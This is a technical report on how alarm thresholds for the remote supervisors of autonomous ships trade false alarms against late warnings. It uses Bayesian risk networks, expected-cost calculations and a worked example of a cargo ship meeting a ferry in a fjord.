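# Alarms for the remote supervisors of autonomous ships: how thresholds trade false alarms against late warnings

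## The ship, the person ashore and the alarm

An autonomous ship can steer, keep clear of other traffic or run its machinery for at least part of a voyage without a person deciding each action. Most designs still keep a person in charge, in an office on land. This remote supervisor watches one or more ships over a data link and steps in when a ship needs help. Nobody can watch several ships closely for hours, so each ship needs a way to alert the supervisor. One way is to estimate during the voyage how likely an accident is or how much harm to expect, and to raise an alarm when the estimate passes a set limit, the alarm threshold. An alarm here is any signal that calls the supervisor's attention to a ship. A low threshold produces many alarms that need no action, while a high one delays the alarm, sometimes until the supervisor can no longer help.

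Little published work deals with alarms of this kind on autonomous ships, and some of the evidence comes from crewed ships and other industries.

### What the ship does and what the supervisor does

A ship may be autonomous in some functions and not in others. It may navigate by itself while engineers aboard tend the machinery, or run its own machinery while a crew aboard navigates. In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a voluntary code for autonomous ships, the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026). The code calls a process autonomous if it can determine control actions under specified conditions without human intervention, and it covers single autonomous functions even where a crew aboard handles the rest.

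*Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships* (Porathe, 2023) divides navigation into two tasks, the second much harder to automate than the first. The first is to avoid running aground. An electronic chart, satellite positioning and an autopilot already do this on ordinary ships, as long as the chart is reliable, the signal holds and the weather is not extreme. The second is to avoid other ships, for which the international collision regulations give programmers little precise guidance. The regulations require navigators to act "in ample time" without specifying how long that is, and two navigators who meet have to choose compatible manoeuvres without consulting each other.

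A common type of collision-avoidance program works in a repeating cycle. It combines radar with the identification signals that ships broadcast to track each nearby vessel. It then simulates a limited set of changes to the ship's course and speed against those tracks, scores each one for collision risk, breaches of the rules and the effort of the manoeuvre, and picks the best. Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025) point out in *Foundation models on the bridge* that this method is limited because it works on geometry. The calculation leaves out a flag that marks divers in the water or a fire on a nearby vessel, though any seafarer would keep well clear of both.

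The person ashore works in a remote operations centre, a facility from which people can operate some or all of a ship's functions. According to Porathe, the operators plan the voyage and upload it to the ship, follow its progress, change the plan, course or speed where necessary, and answer radio calls that the ship passes on. He writes that the operator is legally the captain.

In remote steering, a person ashore makes the control decisions all the time, so each ship occupies one person. A supervisor instead watches while the ship controls itself, and can overrule it. Porathe expects a mature ship to run in this automatic mode 99 per cent of the time. He also doubts that someone who spends years supervising could still handle a ship entirely by hand. He prefers controls that let the supervisor set a heading and speed or drag a waypoint across the chart, with a joystick for emergencies.

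The commercial case for autonomous cargo ships depends on one crew being able to supervise several of them. *This technology makes it possible to be a seafarer—on land*, from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, describes the Reach Remote 1, a 24 m uncrewed vessel that surveys the seabed under remote control and replaces much larger offshore ships. A cargo ship cannot be made smaller in this way because it has to carry the cargo, so SINTEF's researchers want ships independent enough for one crew to oversee several.

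### Ships and centres in service in 2026

According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), a limited number of ships are fully crewless or remotely operated, and more are in trials.

The best-documented centre is at Horten in Norway. Massterly, a joint venture of the shipping company Wilhelmsen and the technology company Kongsberg, runs it for the container ship Yara Birkeland and for Marit and Therese, two cargo ships that cross the Oslofjord for the food wholesaler ASKO. The Advanced Maritime Technology Conference's *Shepherding the Fleet* (2026), a summary of a session by Massterly's managers, lists approval for shore-based operation of one vessel in July 2025, two vessels per operator in October, and a three-vessel trial from February 2026. The chief engineer's job moved ashore. WorkBoat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone* describes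 the first shift, in which one technician in Horten worked with bridge crews who were still aboard. SINTEF reports that by mid-2026 the navigators and captains had not yet moved ashore, and Marit was sailing with two people aboard while she waited for final approval. The shore supervisor of these three ships therefore watches engines and pumps, while someone on the bridge watches for traffic such as a ferry crossing ahead.

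Japan has gone further with navigation. The 134 m container ship Genbu began commercial service in autonomous mode between Kobe and Tokyo on 30 January 2026, according to Mynavi News' *新造定期内航コンテナ船「げんぶ」、世界初・自動運転レベル4相当での商用運航を開始* (2026). Its backers describe the mode as equivalent to Level 4, which means the ship can sail without human intervention within a defined area and under defined conditions. They took the term from cars because shipping has no agreed scale yet. By late March the transport ministry had approved all four ships in the project, including a passenger ferry, and a centre in Nishinomiya was monitoring them by satellite, according to *Taking the Lead in Autonomous Navigation*. Approval to sail without a human at the controls does not mean the bridge is empty, and at the launch the head of the company that manages the Genbu described the technology as a partner that supports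 seafarers.

Smaller craft are ahead of cargo ships in this respect. Haagensen (2026) writes in *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn’t Mean Operating Without People* that his company, Ocean Infinity, runs several uncrewed surveillance vessels in the Middle East at once from one onshore centre. This is a company's account of its own business, and it gives no figures on how often the operators step in.

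It is not yet known whether one person can safely supervise the navigation of several ships. Christensen and colleagues found that most centres give each operator one vessel, and they knew of no published demonstration that one operator could supervise several acceptably in realistic conditions. A controlled study they cite found worse performance with three vessels than with one. The Norwegian trial came later, but it moved only the engineer, not the navigators. In late May 2026 SINTEF and its partners showed in the Oslofjord that one centre can manage several vessels as a fleet, but their account includes no measure of the supervisors' performance.

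### Why the supervisor depends on alarms

An officer on watch aboard a ship has only that ship to think about, and can look out of the window, check the radar and feel the deck move. Designers deliberately give a remote supervisor only a small part of a screen for each ship. In the fleet system that SINTEF describes, the crew ashore sees only the most critical information during normal operation. When a ship runs into difficulty, the system alerts the crew and rearranges the screens to show that ship in full. Massterly is working towards what WorkBoat365 calls low-attention "traffic light" displays. Such a design lets a supervisor watch several ships, but it removes most of the information they would need to notice trouble without an alert.

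More information on the screen would probably not fix this. Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch reviewed recent collisions of crewed merchant ships in its annual report of July 2025. According to MarineLink's *Tech Talk* (2026), the report concluded that people are poor at monitoring, find something else to do when they have too little work, and can be reluctant to use the functions that would warn them. Those findings come from crewed bridges, but there is no obvious reason why a person supervising six quiet ships from an office would do better.

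A person who has not been following a situation doesn't know what is happening in it. When the automation meets conditions outside its design, that person may miss the trouble, misread it or act too late. Automation researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. Porathe describes an operator who has been idle for a long time, or busy with another vessel, when an alarm calls them to the workstation. The operator then has to reconstruct from the screen what happened in the minutes before the alarm.

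### Five outcomes

This report uses one invented example throughout. An 80 m coastal cargo ship with nobody aboard is sailing down a fjord at 12 knots, and a ferry is crossing ahead. One supervisor ashore is watching this ship and five others like it. The length is realistic, as RINA's *Shifting the chief engineer role from ship to shore* gives 80 m for one of the three vessels in the Norwegian trial. MUNIN, a European research project of 2013 to 2015, envisaged six ships per operator on the open ocean and fewer in complex waters, so a fjord with ferries makes the example harder than anything its designers proposed. At 12 knots the ship covers about 370 m a minute, or a nautical mile every five minutes.

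Suppose first that the supervisor should hear of any real danger of collision with the ferry. Four things can happen.

- The ships are on course to collide and the alarm sounds: a justified alarm.
- The ferry is going to pass well clear, no hazard is developing, and the alarm sounds anyway: a false alarm.
- The ships are on course to collide and no alarm sounds: a miss.
- The ferry is going to pass well clear and the system stays quiet: a correct silence.

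This scheme records whether an alarm sounded, but not when. An alarm is late if it leaves the supervisor and the ship less time than they need to avoid harm. If the alarm sounds when the ship is 600 m from the point where the tracks cross, the ship will get there in 97 seconds. In that time the supervisor has to turn to the right screen, understand the encounter and choose a manoeuvre, and the ship has to carry it out. A tally with four boxes would count this correct alarm as a success even though the supervisor may only be able to watch, so late alarms need a separate box.

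Whether an alarm comes too late also depends on what the person receiving it can do. On 23 March 2019 the cruise ship Viking Sky, with 1,373 people aboard and a full engine-room crew, lost all propulsion in a storm off the Norwegian coast. Porathe reconstructed the alarms from an interim investigation report and other accounts. Between five and nine in the morning the diesel generators set off 18 alarms for low lubricating oil, each of which cleared within seconds. At 13:37 one generator set off an alarm for low oil pressure. It shut down eight minutes later, and at 13:58 the whole ship blacked out. The crew restored power when the ship was about a ship's length from grounding. Sheltered water had been roughly half an hour away, so the 13:37 alarm, 21 minutes before the blackout, was probably too late for a captain who wanted to run for shelter, though it may have been early enough for an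 engineer who could add oil. The 18 morning alarms came hours before the blackout but looked like false alarms.

The alarm threshold affects several of these outcomes at once. As the ship and the ferry approach each other, the estimated risk rises. A higher threshold prevents alarms in encounters where the estimate rises a little and then falls, but in a real emergency the estimate also takes longer to reach it. Reducing false alarms therefore tends to delay justified ones, unless the estimate itself improves.

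### Hazards that the ship is already handling

An alarm on an autonomous ship should be judged by whether the supervisor needs to act, rather than by whether a hazard exists, which is the test used so far. The ferry is a real hazard, but the ship's navigation system is there to avoid ferries. If the system has already detected the ferry and planned a turn to starboard that will clear it by a safe distance, the supervisor has nothing to add, and an alarm would waste their time. It would be a nuisance alarm, meaning one that needs no action from the supervisor. Nuisance alarms include all false alarms and all alarms for hazards that the ship was going to deal with by itself.

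The right condition for an alarm is a hazard that the ship will not handle alone. In terms of probability:

P(supervisor needed) = P(hazard) × P(ship fails to resolve it, given the hazard)

Hazards can be much more common than situations that need the supervisor. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the six ships meets ten crossing vessels in an eight-hour watch, that every crossing counts as a hazard, and that the ships fail to resolve one in a thousand. An alarm for every hazard would then sound 60 times a watch, or once every eight minutes, but the supervisor would be needed only about once in 17 watches.

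Changing the condition also changes the score that an alarm system gets for the same behaviour:

| What happens | If any hazard should raise an alarm | If only a hazard the ship will not handle should |
|---|---|---|
| No hazard, alarm | False alarm | False alarm, and so a nuisance |
| No hazard, no alarm | Correct silence | Correct silence |
| Hazard, ship is handling it, alarm | Justified alarm | Nuisance alarm |
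| Hazard, ship is handling it, no alarm | Miss | Correct silence |
| Hazard, ship will not handle it, alarm in time | Justified alarm | Justified alarm |
| Hazard, ship will not handle it, alarm too late | Late alarm | Late alarm |
| Hazard, ship will not handle it, no alarm | Miss | Miss |

The two columns differ only for hazards the ship is handling, but in busy water those make up most of the traffic. A designer who tests against the first column will tune the system to interrupt the supervisor for every ferry, including those the ship is already handling.

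The better condition is harder to compute, because the ship has to assess its own competence as well as the traffic. Some failures are easy to foresee. Christensen and colleagues mention lost sensors and jammed satellite signals, and a ship can check for both. But a program that cannot interpret the divers' flag will find a clear path across the water, rate the risk as low and raise no alarm, because the same inability makes it overestimate its own competence.

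It may also be worth telling the supervisor about hazards that the ship is already handling. Porathe proposes a screen that appears with a chime when another vessel comes too close. An orange border marks it as a warning that needs no manual action, and a dial counts down to the ship's own manoeuvre so that the operator can choose a different one first. By the definition above, this chime is a nuisance whenever the ship's plan is sound. It is useful when the plan is bad and the supervisor can recognise that before the countdown ends. How often that would happen is unknown, because the paper presents a concept and does not test it on operators.

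The Viking Sky is an example of such a bad plan. On Porathe's reading, the ship's engine automation did handle a hazard. Low oil can wreck a generator, so the safety function stopped the generators without anyone deciding whether this was a good place to stop. That protected the machinery but left the ship adrift near the rocks. Whether a hazard is under control therefore has to be judged for the whole ship, not for the system that responds to it. Porathe proposes letting the operator defer the shutdown on screen, with the oil pressure and cylinder temperature still in view.

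## How the ship estimates its own risk

Before the ship in the fjord can raise an alarm, it must estimate its risk over the next few minutes. Much of the published work on computing such estimates comes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) in Trondheim. Its researchers mainly wanted ships to make safer decisions by themselves. They usually mention warning a person ashore as a further use, but that use is still mostly a proposal.

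### Listing what can go wrong

A traditional risk analysis works out how each component of a machine can fail. This is hard for a ship that depends on software, because the software connects parts that the designers meant to keep separate. In *Towards supervisory risk control of autonomous ships*, Utne, Rokseth and colleagues (2020) start instead from systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which treats an accident as a failure of control. Analysts identify commands that would be dangerous and why a controller might issue them. Utne and colleagues apply the method in four steps to an uncrewed ship with a supervisor ashore.

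1. Describe the ship as a hierarchy of controllers. The supervisor plans the voyage and can order a fallback manoeuvre, such as holding position. The guidance system adjusts the route, and lower-level systems run the propulsion and steering.
2. Name the accident and the state that leads to it. Here the accident is a collision, and the dangerous state is that the ship does not keep a safe distance from an obstacle.
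3. List the unsafe control actions. For the guidance system there are four: it sends the ship on a route that passes too close to an obstacle, it plans a safe route that the ship then fails to follow, it gives no new route when the ship needs one, or it gives one too late.
4. Work out the scenarios in which each unsafe action could happen, and their causes.

For the first of these actions, a new route that passes too close, Utne and colleagues found seven scenarios. Applied to the ferry in the fjord, they look like this:

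| Scenario | What the network represents | Some of the causes |
|---|---|---|
| The ferry does something unexpected | Prediction of the ferry's intentions | Type of vessel, traffic density, unclear signals |
| The ship is wrong about its own position or motion | Measurement of own position and motion | Sensor reliability, weather |
| The ship misjudges the ferry's position or speed | Estimate of the ferry's motion | Visibility, weather, tracking reliability |
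| The ship mistakes the ferry for something else | Classification of the obstacle | Visibility, classification reliability |
| The ship avoids the ferry but overlooks another vessel | Time of detection | Own speed, traffic density, detection reliability |
| Every available route passes too close to something | Available routes | Narrow water, traffic density, weather |
| The new route turns more sharply than the ship can | Ability to follow the route | Own speed, weather, turning radius |

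STPA does not rank its findings, so analysts must decide which causes to study in more detail. *Towards an online risk model for autonomous marine systems (AMS)* compares it with two other hazard analyses, using a robot submarine under ice as the example. STPA proved a good basis for a live risk model, especially because it handles interactions between system and software failures. It also had shortcomings, and the paper recommends supplementing it with the other two methods, partly because the human operator's role is changing.

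### From causes to a network

Utne and colleagues add probabilities to the list of scenarios by turning it into a Bayesian belief network, a diagram of causes and effects. Each effect has a table giving the probability of each of its states for every combination of states of its causes.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the ship detects another vessel late in 1 per cent of encounters in clear weather and in 10 per cent in fog, and the forecast gives a 20 per cent chance of fog. The probability of late detection is then 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.028. If the visibility sensor reports fog, the network replaces the forecast with the observation and the probability rises to 0.10. The calculation also works in reverse, from a late detection to its likely cause. If the visibility sensor has failed and the ship has just detected a vessel late, the probability of fog rises from 0.20 to 0.02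 / 0.028, or about 0.71. Such networks therefore suit a ship that can observe only some of the relevant conditions.

The network's structure follows from the STPA results. Causes lead to scenarios, scenarios lead to unsafe control actions, and unsafe control actions lead to the dangerous state at the end of the network. The analysts then check which scenarios affect each other. For instance, mistaking the ferry for something else matters only because it spoils the prediction of the ferry's next move, so the arrow from that mistake goes to the prediction.

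The tables quickly become too large to fill in by hand. Utne and colleagues list six causes that affect the prediction of another vessel's intentions, and the states of these causes can combine in 972 ways. The paper suggests states for every node but gives no probabilities, and its network covers only one of the four unsafe actions.

*Risk-Informed Path Planning* (Gezer, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) uses a shortcut called ranked nodes to fill in its network's tables. An expert gives each cause a weight for how strongly it raises or lowers the effect, plus one figure for how uncertain that influence is, and a formula generates the rest of the table. The network follows the chain of events further than the one by Utne and colleagues, to collision and grounding and then to the severity of each. It also includes the ship's remaining chances of avoiding the accident, which the condition for calling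 the supervisor requires.

### Readings during the voyage

During the voyage, the ship sets the observed nodes from its instruments and charts. In the network by Gezer and colleagues, these include how close another vessel will pass and how soon, its relative speed, the water depth, the distance to shore, the traffic, and whether the present course leads aground. Other nodes rely on historical data or expert judgement. Some inputs can be either fixed or updated live. For example, Utne and colleagues describe giving the positioning system's reliability a fixed value from earlier tests, or monitoring the noise in its signals. Monitoring is better for an alarm because the risk estimate can then rise when the ship's sensors get worse.

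Computing time is unlikely to be an obstacle. Gezer and colleagues measured about 0.19 milliseconds per risk calculation, so their simulated vessel could run about 88,000 of them in the 16.7 seconds it has to produce a new plan.

How far ahead the network can distinguish situations matters more. Gezer and colleagues sort the time to closest approach into five equal bins up to 120 seconds, and put anything later in the last bin. This suits a 36 m vessel looking for a path into a harbour at 3 metres per second. It would seriously limit an alarm, because a ferry ten minutes away would fall in the same bin as one just over two minutes away.

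The ship can estimate its present risk, or simulate the voyage ahead and estimate the risk along it. An alarm needs the second kind of estimate because the supervisor has to hear of a danger before it is acute. Some networks represent change over time with a linked copy of the network for each time step. Kristensen, Liu and Utne (2022), in *Dynamic Risk Analysis of Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, built one for the AutoNaut, a 5 m research vessel that runs on solar and wave power. In their network, the power available in each two-hour step depends on the power available in the previous step and on what the vessel has since generated and used.

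In spring 2021, the AutoNaut lost contact with its operator and ran aground during a 19-day mission off the Norwegian coast, with low batteries, high waves and strong wind. When the researchers entered the conditions of the last ten days into their model, the estimated probability of mission failure rose after about 180 hours and stayed high until the end. They suggest that such a model could indicate when the operator ashore should pay more attention. The result is encouraging, but it is a weak test of the model because they built it after the grounding and entered the forecast storm themselves.

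### From probabilities to an expected cost

For each hazardous event, the network returns a probability and a spread of severities. To combine these into one figure, the ship needs a cost for each severity. The expected risk cost is then

E[C] = Σ_h p(h) × Σ_s p(s|h) × c(s)

where p(h) is the probability of hazardous event h, p(s|h) is the probability of severity s if the event happens, and c(s) is the cost of that severity. The inner sum is the average cost of one such accident. The outer sum multiplies it by the probability of the accident and adds up the hazardous events.

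Suppose the ship in the fjord makes this calculation for the next ten minutes, during which it will travel two nautical miles. All the figures are invented. A later section discusses how to put a price on a life or an oil spill.

| | Collision | Grounding |
|---|---|---|
| Probability in the next ten minutes | 0.002 | 0.0005 |
| Share with minor damage (€50,000) | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Share with serious damage (€2 million) | 0.28 | 0.19 |
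| Share ending in disaster (€50 million) | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Average cost if it happens | €1,595,000 | €920,000 |
| Expected risk cost | €3,190 | €460 |

The total is €3,650. It covers only these ten minutes, so it cannot be compared with a limit calculated per hour or per voyage.

The probabilities assume that the ship's own collision avoidance is working but that nobody ashore intervenes. If they instead assumed that the supervisor would step in, the risk would look low, and the alarm meant to summon the supervisor might never sound.

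### The supervisory risk controller

The ship can act on the estimate before it calls anyone. In *Supervisory Risk Control of Autonomous Surface Ships*, Johansen and Utne (2022) describe a supervisory risk controller, the part of the control system that weighs risk against operating cost. In their case study, it could change which machinery was running, the ship's control mode and its speed, and it chose suitable settings as conditions changed along a route. In the doctoral thesis *Risk-Based Control of Autonomous Surface Ship* (2024), Johansen argues that existing control systems are very good at saving fuel and money but often cannot assess safety, which a crew does routinely.

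Suppose that slowing down for ten minutes in the fjord would halve the probability of collision and cost €200 in delay. The expected saving is €1,595, so the controller slows the ship and the expected risk cost falls to €2,055. An alarm based on the original €3,650 would overstate the risk, because the ship has already reduced it. The alarm should therefore use the risk that remains after the controller chooses its best option.

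In *Development and testing of a risk-based control system for autonomous ships* (2023), Johansen, Blindheim and colleagues connected the risk model to an electronic chart. On two coastal routes, the ship's speed and manoeuvring were similar to a crewed ship's. *Risk-based supervisory control for autonomous ship navigation* (2023) describes a related method that turns the results of a qualitative risk analysis into a numerical optimisation problem for the ship to solve.

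Some crewed offshore vessels already carry a simpler system of this kind. They hold their position with computer-controlled thrusters, and their software continually checks whether they could still do so after any single failure in the thrusters or power supply. If they could not, it alerts the crew. Utne and colleagues call it a "premature" example of live risk modelling because it assumes that conditions stay the same and does not calculate risk.

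### Other measures of risk

A network's output can be reduced to a number other than expected cost. *Risk-Aware Obstacle Avoidance Algorithm for Real-Time Applications* (2026) uses the probability of a hazardous event directly and weighs it against the length of the path. This avoids assigning a cost to accidents, but it gives a scraped hull the same weight as a sinking.

Gezer and colleagues use a score between 0 and 1, which they call a risk index. They give five levels of severity the weights 0, 4, 16, 64 and 256 and divide each by 256. The average weight over the possible severities gives an index r_h for each hazardous event, and the combined index is

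r = 1 − Π_h (1 − r_h)

where Π_h means multiplying over all hazardous events. If the index for collision is 0.10 and the index for grounding is 0.05, the combined index is 1 − 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.145. Their path planner rejects any stretch of route on which the index exceeds 0.15 at any sampled point, so it would just accept this one. Because every point in the water has a score on the same scale, the planner can compare routes easily. The weights are a choice, however, and these ones make a catastrophe only four times as bad as a critical accident such as a hull breach. In the fjord example, a disaster costs 25 times as much as serious damage.

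The choice of risk measure can change what the ship does. In *Evaluating the effect of risk metrics for supporting operational decision-making*, Kristensen, Maidana and colleagues (2025) compared expected economic loss, the risk to an individual person and the probability of a hazardous event. They used each measure to plan the path of an uncrewed surface vessel following an underwater robot, in simulations and with a real vessel in the Trondheimsfjord. Each measure influenced the planned path, and they conclude that designers should consider how the choice of measure may affect safety.

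For example, suppose the ship in the fjord can either hold its course or turn towards the shore. Turning would halve the probability of collision to 0.001 but raise the probability of grounding to 0.002. Of the index's five severity levels, minor damage counts as the second-lowest, serious damage as the second-highest and disaster as the highest.

| Measure | Hold course | Turn towards shore | Lower risk |
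|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a hazardous event | 0.0025 | 0.0030 | Hold course |
| Expected risk cost | €3,650 | €3,435 | Turn |
| Risk index | 0.000237 | 0.000241 | Hold course, narrowly |

The turn would probably reduce the risk to individuals, because grounding a ship with nobody aboard endangers few people, while hitting a ferry endangers many. The turn would therefore bring the ship closer to its alarm threshold under one measure of risk and further from it under another.

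### The link and the supervisor as causes

The ship's risk also depends on the people ashore and the connection to them. *Development of risk indicators for losing navigational control of autonomous ships* (Guo, 2022) examines this for an autonomous passenger ferry in trial operation. The network calculates the probability of losing navigational control from indicators of the technical equipment, the environment and the capacity of the remote supervisors. The four critical indicators were strong wind, battery health, the communication delay between ship and shore, and the share of data packets lost in transit. Guo recommends showing these to the operators in the shore centre and using them to define procedures for taking over safely.

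Including the link and the supervisor makes the risk estimate more realistic but harder to use for alarms. When the link deteriorates, the risk rises and the alarm becomes less likely to arrive in time. If one ship takes up all the supervisor's attention, the estimated risk rises on the other five, which may then raise alarms that make the supervisor even busier. One solution is to compute two estimates. The ship would raise an alarm based on the risk if nobody intervenes, and could slow down without waiting for help based on the risk given the present link and supervisor.

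### Where the estimate breaks down

Many of the probabilities are expert judgements. Gezer and colleagues set their weights themselves and did not calibrate the network against accident data. They therefore use its results to compare positions and warn against reading them as accident rates. Kristensen, Liu and Utne took most of their starting probabilities from sources such as weather statistics and traffic maps, but marked three sets as assumptions. In one of these sets, for the strength of the current, the printed probabilities add up to 0.8 instead of 1.

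Such errors matter less for a path planner than for an alarm. If every probability is three times too high, the safest route is still the safest. An alarm compares the estimate with a fixed limit, so the size of the estimate matters. If the true probability of collision in the fjord is between a third of and three times the estimated 0.002, the expected risk cost is between about €1,500 and €10,000.

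Averages also hide rare disasters. The two disaster outcomes in the fjord have a combined probability of about 1 in 22,000, yet they account for €2,250 of the €3,650. A 7.3 per cent chance of minor damage costing €50,000 would have the same expected cost, though few supervisors would regard the two situations as equally urgent. Gezer and colleagues mention as one alternative the conditional value at risk, which averages only the worst outcomes, such as the worst 1 in 10,000. By that measure the fjord scores about €23.6 million, assuming collision and grounding do not happen together, and the minor damage scores €50,000. However, this measure depends almost entirely on the probabilities of very rare events, which are the hardest to estimate.

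The combination rule for the risk index treats hazardous events as independent, although they often share causes. A blackout, for example, can leave a ship unable to avoid either the ferry or the rocks. The probability of a collision and a grounding in the same ten minutes would be one in a million if the two were independent, but 1 in 2,000 if every grounding came from a blackout that also caused a collision. The expected-cost formula does not require independence, but it assumes that the costs of the events add up. A ship that hits a ferry and then drifts ashore without power may do more harm than the combined total from two separate accidents.

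The estimate also leaves out factors that the analysts did not model. The network by Gezer and colleagues considers only the vessel that will pass closest, even if several are approaching, and assumes that other vessels keep their course and speed. It does not include the collision regulations, so their planner may pass a vessel on the forbidden side if the estimated risk there is low.

Finally, the output does not show how much evidence lies behind the model. A collision probability of 0.002 looks the same whether it comes from ten years of records or from one afternoon's discussion among experts. *A Systematic Review of Risk Metrics for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Utne, 2025) calls for measures that account for uncertainty and cover both immediate and long-term risk, and adds that the human supervisor needs information about the risks too. In the fjord example, a supervisor who saw "€1,500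 to €10,000" on the screen instead of "€3,650" would at least know how rough the estimate was.

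## Choosing thresholds on probability and expected cost

The risk model on the ship in the fjord estimates the expected risk cost of the next ten minutes at €3,650. The alarm threshold determines whether that is high enough to alert the supervisor ashore, and someone has to choose that threshold because the model does not supply one.

### Limits in published designs

The supervisory risk controller from Trondheim is the closest published work to a risk-based alarm because it weighs risk against cost while the ship sails. An alarm needs to make the same comparison, with the supervisor's attention as one of the costs. *Human-autonomy collaboration in supervisory risk control of autonomous ships* (Johansen and Utne, 2024), a paper in Johansen's thesis, *Risk-Based Control of Autonomous Surface Ship*, examines how people and the controller work together.

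Two other Norwegian designs set an explicit limit on risk, but in both the ship responds without alerting anyone ashore. The first is an NTNU master's thesis, *Online risk modeling for autonomous ships with experimental results* (2019), about a ship that holds its position with computer-controlled thrusters. A Bayesian belief network estimates the risk of collision from the ship's situation awareness, the weather and the power supply. If the estimated probability that the risk is high exceeds a preset value, the ship acts to reduce it. The author tested three scenarios: lost situation awareness, extreme weather, and inadequate power and maintenance. The tests began in pure simulation, then added control hardware in the loop, and ended with a model ship in a laboratory. The thesis concludes that the ship made the right decision for each event.

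So a threshold on a network's output can drive a control system, at least at model scale. But three scenarios built around trouble give little idea of how often the ship would cross the threshold on an ordinary day, when false alarms arise. The threshold also applies to the belief that the risk is "high", which is different from the probability of a collision. A belief of 0.6 means that the situation probably belongs in the category "high", but nobody can compare the threshold with the cost of an alarm until someone specifies what chance of collision that category stands for.

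Gezer and colleagues call their limit of 0.15 on the risk index a design parameter. They apply it to the highest value along a stretch of route so that a short dangerous part is not missed when the rest is safe. An alarm should probably use the highest value too.

The risk that a limit of 0.15 allows depends on the severity weights. A collision certain to damage the propeller and cause minor injuries would count as "moderate", with a weight of 16 out of 256, or 0.0625. If a grounding of the same severity were also certain, the combined index would be 1 − 0.9375² = 0.121, and the planner would accept the route. The network spreads its probabilities over several severities, so this case may never occur. But a catastrophe alone would need a probability of 15 per cent to reach the limit. The ship in the fjord has an index of 0.000237, more than 600 times below the limit. A limit that works for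 one network and one set of weights therefore can't be assumed to work for another.

In the algorithm as Gezer and colleagues print it, the planner stops searching only when it finds a route to the goal. On a supervised ship, it could instead alert the supervisor if it has not found a route under the limit in time. The planner also stores the probability of each hazardous event at every point it examines, and they suggest sending the resulting risk map to a remote control centre. A supervisor who received the map with the alarm could see where the danger was and whether it came from the ferry or the rocks.

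### Deriving a limit from costs

Another way to choose the limit is to ask when an alarm is worth its cost. Let k be the cost of one alarm, including the supervisor's time, any delay to the ship and the attention taken from the other five ships. Let e be the share of the expected loss that a timely response averts. This share falls as the alarm comes later, because people need from about 20 seconds to several minutes to take over, according to research cited by Christensen and colleagues.

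If the ship stays silent, the expected loss is E[C]. If it raises the alarm, the expected loss is k + (1 − e) × E[C], because the company pays for the alarm and bears the part of the loss that the supervisor cannot avert. The alarm is the cheaper choice when

e × E[C] > k, or equivalently E[C] > k/e.

With k = €500 and e = 0.8, the limit is €625. In the fjord, staying silent has an expected cost of €3,650. Raising the alarm has an expected cost of €1,230, made up of €500 for the alarm and €730 for the remaining fifth of the loss, so the ship should call the supervisor.

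The same rule gives a probability limit for any single hazardous event. If the event costs L on average, the ship should raise the alarm when the event's probability p exceeds k/(e × L). A collision costs €1,595,000 on average, so its limit is 500/(0.8 × 1,595,000), or about 0.0004. A grounding costs €920,000 on average, so its limit is about 0.0007. The estimated probability of collision is 0.002, about five times the limit for collision. The estimated probability of grounding is 0.0005, which is below the limit for grounding.

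Separate limits of this kind can miss cases where the combined expected cost is too high. Suppose the probability of collision were 0.00035 and that of grounding 0.0006. Neither would reach its limit, but their combined expected cost would be €1,110, well above €625. The ship should therefore add up the expected costs of the hazardous events and compare the total with the limit.

If nobody responded, only about one in 2,550 of the alarms raised exactly at a limit of 0.0004 would be followed by a collision. Such a low limit is justified on expected cost because a needless alarm costs €500 and an average collision costs more than 3,000 times as much. This assumes that the supervisor answers the 2,550th alarm as promptly as the first, which is doubtful for reasons discussed in a later section.

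The limit also depends on the period that the estimate covers. If the ship calculated its risk for the next minute instead of the next ten, and the risk were spread evenly, E[C] would be €365, below the €625 limit, and the ship would raise no alarm. Over an hour at the same level of risk, E[C] would be €21,900, even though the situation in the fjord is the same. The period should match the time over which one response by the supervisor makes a difference, and a company's procedures have to state the limit as €625 per ten minutes.

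### The risk that remains after the ship has acted

E[C] in this rule should be the risk that remains after the ship's own best action. In the fjord, €2,055 remained after the ship slowed down, which is still above the €625 threshold. If an early turn to starboard would instead cut the probability of collision to 0.0001 without bringing the ship closer to the rocks, the collision would contribute about €160 and the grounding €460. The total of about €620 is below the threshold, so the ship would make the turn without calling anyone.

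Some controllers already have most of the inputs for this calculation. In *Risk-based supervisory control for autonomous ship navigation*, the ship could take the remaining risk from its optimised plan. The paper presents its method as a way to let ships make more of the complex decisions themselves, but accepts that human supervisors are still necessary for safety and liability.

However, the calculation must allow for the ship's plan being wrong. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the turn will fail and leave the probability of collision at 0.002, the overall probability is 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.002 = 0.000195. The expected cost rises to about €770, and the ship should call after all. Even a small chance of failure is enough to change the decision, and that chance is very hard to estimate, as the case of the divers' flag showed.

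The share e must refer to the remaining risk too. A ship that has already slowed and turned has used up the easiest remedies, and the supervisor may be able to avert only half of the risk that is left. That would raise the limit from €625 to €1,000. At e = 0.1 the limit is €5,000, and an alarm at €2,055 would cost more than it saved. The estimate of e should count everything the supervisor can do, including actions that do not involve steering the ship. If a ship loses all power near the shore, for example, a supervisor who cannot restart the engine can still call a tug or warn the ferry.

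### Why use two limits

A designer can set one limit on the probability of a hazardous event and another on the expected risk cost, and the two limits respond to different dangers. For example, the probability limit could be 0.01, again for ten minutes, while the cost limit stays at €625.

| Hazardous event | Probability | Loss if it happens | Expected cost | Above 0.01? | Above €625? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
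| Scrape against a quay | 0.02 | €10,000 | €200 | Yes | No |
| Disaster with a ferry | 0.00002 | €50 million | €1,000 | No | Yes |
| Collision in the fjord | 0.002 | €1,595,000 on average | €3,190 | No | Yes |

The second and third rows show the reason for the cost limit. With a limit on probability alone, the alarm would not sound for a possible disaster until its chance reached 1 in 100.

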